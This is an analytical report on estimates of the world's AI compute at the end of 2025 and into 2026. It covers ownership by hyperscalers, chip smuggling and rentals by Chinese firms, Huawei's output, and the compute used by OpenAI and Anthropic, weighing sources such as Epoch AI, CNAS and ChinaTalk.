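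Correcting the Trainium2 count removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total. The TPU revision two months earlier had added about 0.8 million, so the two changes nearly canceled out. But Amazon's estimated AI compute fell by roughly a quarter, while Google's rose substantially.

### Compute by owner at the end of 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's AI compute. TPUs made up almost 4 million of this, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI also estimated that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

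The table's approximate Nvidia figures for each company are the shares above, with the correction for bulk discounts, multiplied by Nvidia's estimated sales outside China. Those sales were about 4.4 million H100e through 2024 and 8.7 million in 2025, including an extrapolation for November and December. The other chips, also approximate counts, are TPUs for Google, Trainium and its predecessors for Amazon, and AMD's chips for the rest.

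| Owner | Nvidia chips (million H100e) | Other chips (million H100e) | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Meta | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Amazon | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Oracle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

These add up to 13.5 million H100e, or about 68% of a world total of 20 million. The difference from 71% comes mostly from rounding and the extrapolation. Google would still lead after any likely error in the Nvidia shares. If it bought 5% of Nvidia's chips in 2025 instead of 9%, its total would fall by less than 0.4 million H100e. Meta's and Amazon's totals are too close to rank.

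The estimates for two owners outside the top five, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, depend less on Nvidia's revenue. CoreWeave's estimate is 852,000 H100e, with a suspiciously narrow interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100e, based on the capacity of its two sites near Memphis. This may be too low because it leaves out most chips that had arrived but weren't running.

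Most of the table depends on Nvidia's total sales, and one check on that total failed too. In October 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed shipments outside China equal to 3 million Blackwells by the usual count, while Epoch AI's model has 2.54 million for the same period. At 2.53 H100e each, the missing 460,000 chips would add almost 1.2 million H100e, more than all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips combined. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved. The prices in its model may be too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of its cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes, in which case the missing compute would be somewhat smaller.

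In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States. This doesn't confirm the hyperscalers' 71%, because it measures where chips are rather than who owns them. The 72% excludes Microsoft's chips in Europe, which count toward the 71%, and includes CoreWeave's American chips, which don't.

These totals went out of date quickly. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in 2025 came to more than 10 million H100e, so at that growth rate 2026 would add over 25 million, more than all the compute in the April count.

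### The chips without a named owner

The five hyperscalers own around 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies that bought through official channels own roughly another 13%. That leaves about a quarter, or about 3.4 million H100e, without a named owner. That amount is more than Microsoft's fleet and about six times SpaceXAI's.

Much of the remainder probably belongs to the dozens of neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue, or about $29 billion, to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote. Companies usually own the hardware in these projects, and many are neoclouds, so the two groups overlap. Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e in September 2025, accounts for a small part. Smuggled chips were also in this category until late April 2026, when Epoch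 AI's changelog for Chip Owners recorded a separate estimate for them.

Mistakes in the rest of the count also end up in "Other". On April 15, nine days after the launch, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". The error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. The correction made Chip Owners consistent with Chip Sales again.

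Neither dataset includes chips that Nvidia hasn't sold yet. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, recorded at cost. At its gross margin of about 75%, those goods would sell for around $84 billion, more than its data center customers paid in any quarter of 2025. Epoch AI compares the inventory to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, which understates it because sales are recorded at selling prices. Much of the inventory was presumably parts and unfinished products rather than working chips, but it could still let Nvidia increase deliveries sharply within a few months.

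The deployment lag causes the opposite problem, since the ownership figures can credit Microsoft with hardware that is still in a factory in Taiwan.

The count leaves out Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and chips from several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, though most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The missing chips could be a larger share of a single lab's compute, since OpenAI has signed a major deal with Cerebras, one of the start-ups.

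## Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. This makes China the largest real case of compute missing from sellers' records. Nvidia's accounts don't show any of it as business with China. When a smuggler buys through a company in Malaysia, the seller records a sale to Malaysia, and the chips count in the unattributed share of Nvidia's sales. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, they count toward the fleet of the cloud company that owns them. Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes.

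### Early smuggling estimates

Early estimates of chip smuggling were small. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of banned chips to reach China that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. They had few known cases to count, so they also asked what smugglers could achieve in 2025 if they tried to operate on a large scale.

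Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers might set up shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors, which would get about 1,500 GPUs into China in 2025. Smugglers could instead open real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send much of the hardware on to China, which would bring in about 14,000. A cloud company has a plausible reason to buy thousands of GPUs, but sellers check large buyers more carefully. Grunewald and Aird's overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They had lowered it partly because of a general sense that smuggling is harder than it seems from afar.

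The forecast was far too low. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the forecast and above the top of its interval. But Grunewald and Aird were right about how large-scale smuggling might work, since the biggest alleged cases involve bulk orders by a cloud company and a front company.

Grunewald and Tim Fist made a new estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. By then, reporters from six news outlets had found evidence of large deals. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per GPU. Grunewald and Fist simulated the same two kinds of smuggling as in 2023, but could now take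 some inputs, such as order sizes, from reported cases.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers could have advertised the same GPUs, and some may have listed chips they only hoped to get, but the count also leaves out chips already sold.

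### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. *Diversion and resale* put the number of H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI compute. The estimate averages two others, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain (diversion) and one of chips on sale in China (resale).

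The diversion estimate starts from cases documented in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e, or 89%. The largest of the other ten involved 10,000 H100s, and the smallest involved a college student with six A100s.

Epoch AI first reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then discounts all the cases by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. Using midpoints, this leaves

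(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 28,000) × 0.8 ≈ 151,000 H100e.

The last step is to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of all smuggling, so the total is 151,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 606,000 H100e. The median estimate for diversion in its full simulation is 530,000 H100e.

In this calculation, three-quarters of the estimated compute comes from the allowance for undetected smuggling rather than from known cases. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI used rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier deals. That is a fair reason to expect a higher detection rate than for drugs, but it doesn't show that the rate is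 25%.

Epoch AI allows for a detection rate of 10% to 80% (a footnote to its report gives 60% as the upper end). With the 151,000 unchanged, a 10% rate would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100e, and an 80% rate would mean 190,000. The 90% interval for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of its width could come from this assumption.

The allowance also multiplies the effect of each new case. Without Supermicro, the same formula gives about 270,000 H100e, less than half the estimate that includes it. An indictment doesn't change how much smuggling has already happened, so a newly discovered case should raise the assumed detection rate as well as the total. The newsletter ChinaTalk had a milder version of this problem. Aqib Zakaria wrote in its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the Supermicro news had raised the median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

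The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers and, following CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints, 75 sellers and about 1,560 chips, multiply to about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to 144,000. For 2025, it allows for a few much larger sellers between April and July, when the US had also banned the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million in chips. The resale estimate through 2025 has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

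Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate. This happens because the combined estimate averages simulated values from two lopsided distributions, where a few very high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't, because five of the documented cases appear in both estimates and the same journalists supplied much of the evidence for each.

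Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100 equivalents. Its own model supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 90% interval starts at 290,000 and the documented cases total about 150,000 after the discounts.

Other estimates are similar. Zakaria estimates a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But Zakaria took the 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS work. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three.

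Part of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Zakaria counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS's model includes many A100s, and Epoch AI converts the model's 2024 total to only 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than in Zakaria's estimate.

### Supermicro, Megaspeed and the Malaysian trade gap

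US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. They specify that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100e at the average price in Epoch AI's entry for the case, about $17,700 per H100e. Prosecutors also say that the front company couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. If so, between 70,000 and 141,000 H100e reached China. The defendants had not yet stood trial when Epoch AI published its estimate.

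The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 GPUs' worth of equipment at its sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, been in warehouses, or been on their way to a new data center. Epoch AI's lower limit of zero allows for the possibility that none went to China.

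C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records along with trade data. It found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Its $4.6 billion figure for the company's imports comes from the same press reports. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate diversion because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

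Supermicro and Megaspeed are both inputs to Epoch AI's model, so neither can confirm its total. Customs statistics are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis that compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

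Smuggling would explain why only China's import records show the full amount. China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the US has banned, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to label the servers as something else. CNAS mentions smugglers who relabeled shipments as tea or toys.

But two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, and customs offices have different rules for goods that pass through a third country. Freight costs are too small to explain much of the gap, though goods in transit might. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips.

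If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro price. Smuggled servers often sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, and if the Chinese figures reflect that markup, the gap is only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Since Malaysia is only one route, both amounts fit Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but they would also fit a total of 300,000 or 1.5 million. The indictment or Bloomberg may have already described some of these servers.

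An earlier sign in the trade data was more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was also building large data centers at the time, and Taiwan's export figures can't show whether the hardware stayed there.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can use Blackwell chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, described a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 38,000 H100e) from a Japanese cloud provider. It also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centers in Southeast Asia. Such arrangements were legal when it was writing in May 2026. Estimates of smuggling leave these chips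 out because they never enter China.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) estimated that China could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is so wide because the lower figure is based on the deals that journalists have found, while the upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out.

King calculated the upper figure by starting with the roughly 20 million H100e that companies had sold since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading US labs use leaves about 11 million. King then looked more closely at the owners in Epoch AI's "Other" category and reduced the figure to about 9 million. This is an upper limit rather than a realistic estimate, because Chinese companies could be using all of it only if Microsoft, Amazon and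 Google had no other cloud customers except the leading US labs.

The 670,000 isn't a firm minimum either. King includes capacity in Malaysia that Chinese companies are renting "or will be renting", and as CoreWeave's contracts showed, a signed contract can precede working chips by a year or more. But journalists may have missed many small rentals. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

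ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, the most uncertain being a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria also added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The multiplier resembles the detection rate in the smuggling estimates and is just as hard to check. Zakaria asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

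Zakaria also argued that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large-scale training because the data centers are too far away. This seems wrong, because the chips in a training cluster mainly exchange data with one another, so their distance from the engineers matters little. Carnegie's examples are also of training.

The US government apparently didn't have a better estimate. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. The agency began this work after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, drew attention to the practice.

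Restrictions followed in November. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners now faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If that applies to capacity, Chinese customers could still use up to 49%. It also reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen sharply to $2.8 million. The price could have risen because fewer chips were getting through or because more companies wanted them, so it doesn't help much in estimating how many were smuggled.

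A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the chip ban (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Estimates made before then, including King's, cover a period when a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy.

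### Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production have differed by a factor of four, although Chinese-made chips should be easier to count than smuggled or rented ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. Its estimate for 2024 was 507,000.

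A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and the older 910B as about 0.34. SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure equals about 550,000 H100e, while 200,000 chips would equal at most 152,000. The gap of close to 400,000 H100e is nearly as large as Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 for smuggled chips.

Foreign parts may explain some of the gap. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI writes that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both parts in 2024 and 2025. Kessler's number would be more plausible if it estimated what Chinese factories could make without that stock, but he was describing Huawei's production. Officials defending export controls also have a reason to prefer a low figure.

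Huawei hasn't confirmed either number. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 800,000, but this is so close to SemiAnalysis's figure that the two may share sources.

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips, based on how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 are 950PRs, a new model that doesn't use HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use leftover Samsung memory and HBM smuggled in 2025. The rest are 950DTs, about 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, which somewhat supports the total but not this breakdown.

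These chips equal only about 880,000 H100e because the 950's 8-bit speed is roughly half that of an H100 and lower than that of the 910C. Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but its compute grows by only about 60%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. Even if Huawei's output were 50% higher than estimated, it would be less than 6% of Nvidia's.

### The Horinger data center

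In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei could be running at its campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings, but the buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye excluded that zone because AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones. In the other two zones they found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. They estimated that these buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power, based on the type, size and number of cooling units.

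To tell whether the buildings were in use, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored "ghosts" that turning fans leave in satellite images. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the first as starting by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026.

Cooling capacity shows only how much equipment a building could hold, so Epoch AI multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, to get 170 megawatts for the three buildings. The type of chip is also an assumption, which Cottier and Bye based on what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site had 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

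That is about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,210 for GB200s. Estimating Horinger's compute from its power using figures for Nvidia's latest chips would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.5.

Cottier and Bye compared the result with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The result implied that Horinger had about a ninth of those chips, which Cottier and Bye found plausible. The check is weak, since a count twice or half as large would also have seemed plausible.

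The data centers are more useful as a test of Kessler's figure. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100e. If all its chips are 910Cs, as Epoch AI thinks, there are about 162,000 of them. Together the two sites would have 267,000. At 200,000 Ascends a year, Huawei would need 16 months to make that many and would have almost none left for other customers. Kessler's figure therefore looks too low for Huawei's total output, although the wide interval for Horinger and the assumption about chip type leave some doubt.

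If Huawei really had sold 907,000 910Cs, these two sites would account for less than a third of them. Some of the others are probably at another Huawei site, in Wuhu, which Cottier and Bye think is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The rest are presumably in smaller data centers.

### China's total compute

ChinaTalk added up all the compute available to Chinese companies as of April 2026, including chips they had bought legally, such as the H20.

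| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a stated 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Those limits are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the interval is too wide if the errors are independent. A company that can't smuggle chips may rent more of them, and a link like that between the errors would make the total even less uncertain.

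In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the compute that China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria didn't compare numbers until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted an estimate to match the other's. But Corvino admits to much more guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. With uncertainties this large, such a close match must be partly luck.

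About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e would be inside China, or 9% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate puts about 10% of AI compute in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. The two estimates cover different periods and share some data on Huawei, but the customs records are at least a separate source for the imported chips.

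A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

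## Estimating what each lab uses, April to September 2026

On April 8, 2026, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo that estimated Anthropic's compute, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. It expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, when OpenAI planned to have more than 10 GW.

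OpenAI had reason to want the gap to look large. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI had recently raised $122 billion and planned to spend about $600 billion on data centers and chips by 2030, and that skeptics thought it was spending too fast. Anthropic had just announced a powerful model called Mythos, and Quartz noted that both companies were moving toward selling shares to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that some competitors were spending recklessly. OpenAI replied in the memo that Anthropic's caution looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

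Anthropic neither confirmed nor disputed the figures. It referred reporters to its statement from earlier that week, which announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Ghaffary put the amount at about 3.5 GW. If all of that arrived in 2027, it would supply most of the 4 GW that OpenAI expected Anthropic to add that year, so OpenAI could have based much of its forecast on announced deals.

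Neither Key Context nor Ghaffary reported how OpenAI arrived at 1.4 GW for 2025. It probably didn't work backwards from Anthropic's revenue, which would have given a very different answer. In January, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had grown in line with its compute, reaching over $20 billion a year on about 1.9 GW. At that ratio, Anthropic's $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 would imply about 0.9 GW, and the $30 billion it announced in early April would imply almost 3 GW. But Anthropic can't have tripled its capacity in three months on the roughly $3 billion it reportedly spent on compute in the first quarter.

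The 1.4 GW figure has since appeared in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), which gives a projection from the newsletter Measured AI that puts Anthropic at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027. The 2025 figure probably comes from the memo rather than a second estimate. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel put OpenAI at 2 GW and Anthropic at "less than 2" at the start of 2026, which fits the memo but is too vague to test it.

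Measured AI's figures for 2026 and 2027 are higher than OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI wrote its memo before some of Anthropic's largest deals, including an agreement in May to rent an entire SpaceX site with about 280,000 H100e.

### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that the leading labs were using at the end of 2025. The estimates include these four labs and SpaceXAI, whose figure is based largely on company filings.

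| Lab | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |

Only OpenAI's range is narrow enough for a competitor to plan around, because its upper bound is less than twice its lower bound. Anthropic's range is slightly too wide.

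The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and more tentative version of this work, suggests that 12 million to 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, depending on the deployment lag. The five labs would therefore have used 38% to 51% of the total, which leaves a plausible amount for everyone else.

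The estimate for OpenAI starts with the power figures that Friar published, which were 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts the 2025 figure for possible errors, multiplying 1,900 MW by 1.04 in case OpenAI's total is slightly wrong and by 0.99 for the small chance that OpenAI meant facility power rather than IT power. This gives about 1,950 MW. Epoch AI doesn't explain why it expects OpenAI's total to be too low rather than too high, but the effect is small.

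Epoch AI then estimates which chips used this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI kept its old chips and that each year's new ones had the same mix of models Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. It divides the added power among the models in proportion to how much power the chips Nvidia sold of each would need. For example, if Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500 W chip and a 1,000 W chip, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW of a 100 MW increase to the first and 40 MW to the second.

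Finally, Epoch AI converts each GPU model's power to H100e, using the same power-per-GPU figures that fitted CoreWeave's fleet. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100e, compared with about 1,210 for GB200s and 340 for A100s. Subtracting each year's published estimate from the next year's gives the total's growth.

| Period | IT power added | H100e added | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
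| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | 283,000 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 1,357,000 | 1,040 |

OpenAI's early fleet mixed A100s and H100s, and the chips OpenAI added in 2024 were almost entirely Hoppers. The figure for 2025 implies that Blackwells used about two-thirds of the power added that year. OpenAI would have ended 2025 with about 1.3 million H100e if it had added only Hoppers that year, and about 2 million if it had added only Blackwells. A competitor who learned what share of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells could therefore narrow the estimate considerably.

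Friar didn't say whether the figures were IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because facility power would mean OpenAI had "just over 1 million" H100e, which seems too low. But the total is that low only with a PUE of about 1.7, the least efficient value Epoch AI allows. With a PUE of 1.3, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100e, which is within the published interval and not obviously too low.

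OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, is better evidence. If spending grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was paying about $10 billion a year by the end of 2024 and about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Using rental prices from the time, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. This is 6% below the estimate from power.

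The two methods agree less well for 2024. Spending gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), while power gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). The estimates are compatible because their intervals overlap, but we still need to explain why the spending estimate is almost a third higher.

OpenAI may have paid more than Epoch AI assumes. Paying $10 billion a year for 384,000 H100e works out to about $3 per H100e-hour, the price of a one-year H100 rental in 2023, and OpenAI may still have had contracts at that price. Its spending may also have started to rise quickly only during 2025. If it was paying $8 billion a year in December 2024 instead of $10 billion, that alone would remove nearly all of the difference.

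Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending method requires guessing how a year's total was spread over the months. Both methods give nearly the same fleet size for 2025, but different growth rates. The power figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold that year, while the spending figures imply 3.2-fold.

### Anthropic's power and its cloud bill

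Anthropic had published no comparable total, so Epoch AI started with the 1.4 GW estimate in OpenAI's memo. It used a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, because OpenAI is a rival and its estimate might be biased. The lower end also accounts for most of the possibility that the 1.4 GW referred to facility power.

Anthropic's chips are more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 used about 52% of the power, at roughly 760 H100e per megawatt. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs used the rest, at about 977 H100e per megawatt. The average is

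0.52 × 760 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per megawatt,

and multiplying this by 1,377 MW, the middle of the power range, gives 1.19 million H100e.

The split between chips has little effect on the estimate. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would lower it only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. An error in the memo would matter much more. If Anthropic had 1.0 GW, its compute would be about 870,000 H100e. The central estimate is therefore essentially OpenAI's estimate converted into H100e.

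The memo's figure for Anthropic's power also conflicts with what Anthropic reportedly spent. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but by the memo's figures it had 74% as much power as OpenAI. If a gigawatt cost both companies the same, Anthropic's spending would have paid for only about 0.8 GW.

Epoch AI suggests several explanations. The first is that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, so its annual bill reflects a smaller average fleet. This probably explains only a little. Epoch AI's central assumption about Anthropic's growth implies that Anthropic was spending about $11.4 billion a year by the end of 2025, which fits the roughly $3 billion reported for the next quarter. OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year by then, so the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's rises only from 42% to 47%.

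Cheaper chips could explain more. To get 1.19 million H100e for $11.4 billion a year, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.10 per H100e-hour. OpenAI's spending and the compute estimate derived from it imply about $1.70. A difference that large is possible, since Amazon and Google design their own chips and don't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Long-term H100 contracts cost $1.30 per hour in August 2025, so Anthropic would have needed a discount of only about 15% from that price.

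Trainium2 also needs more power than Nvidia's Blackwells for the same compute. Anthropic therefore has 68% as much compute as OpenAI, slightly lower than the 74% for power. The remaining possibility is that the two figures cover different things. For instance, the power estimate might include sites that Anthropic had not yet started paying for.

OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so if the memo is biased, Anthropic's true capacity was probably above 1.4 GW. But the spending figures suggest it was below 1.4 GW, so a biased memo would make Anthropic's cloud bill even harder to explain.

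The best physical check is Project Rainier, Amazon's data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and needed over 600 MW of IT power. The Mississippi site had about 200,000 more H100e. An industry analyst says Amazon built it for Anthropic too, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably its only user, but the evidence for this is weaker than for Indiana.

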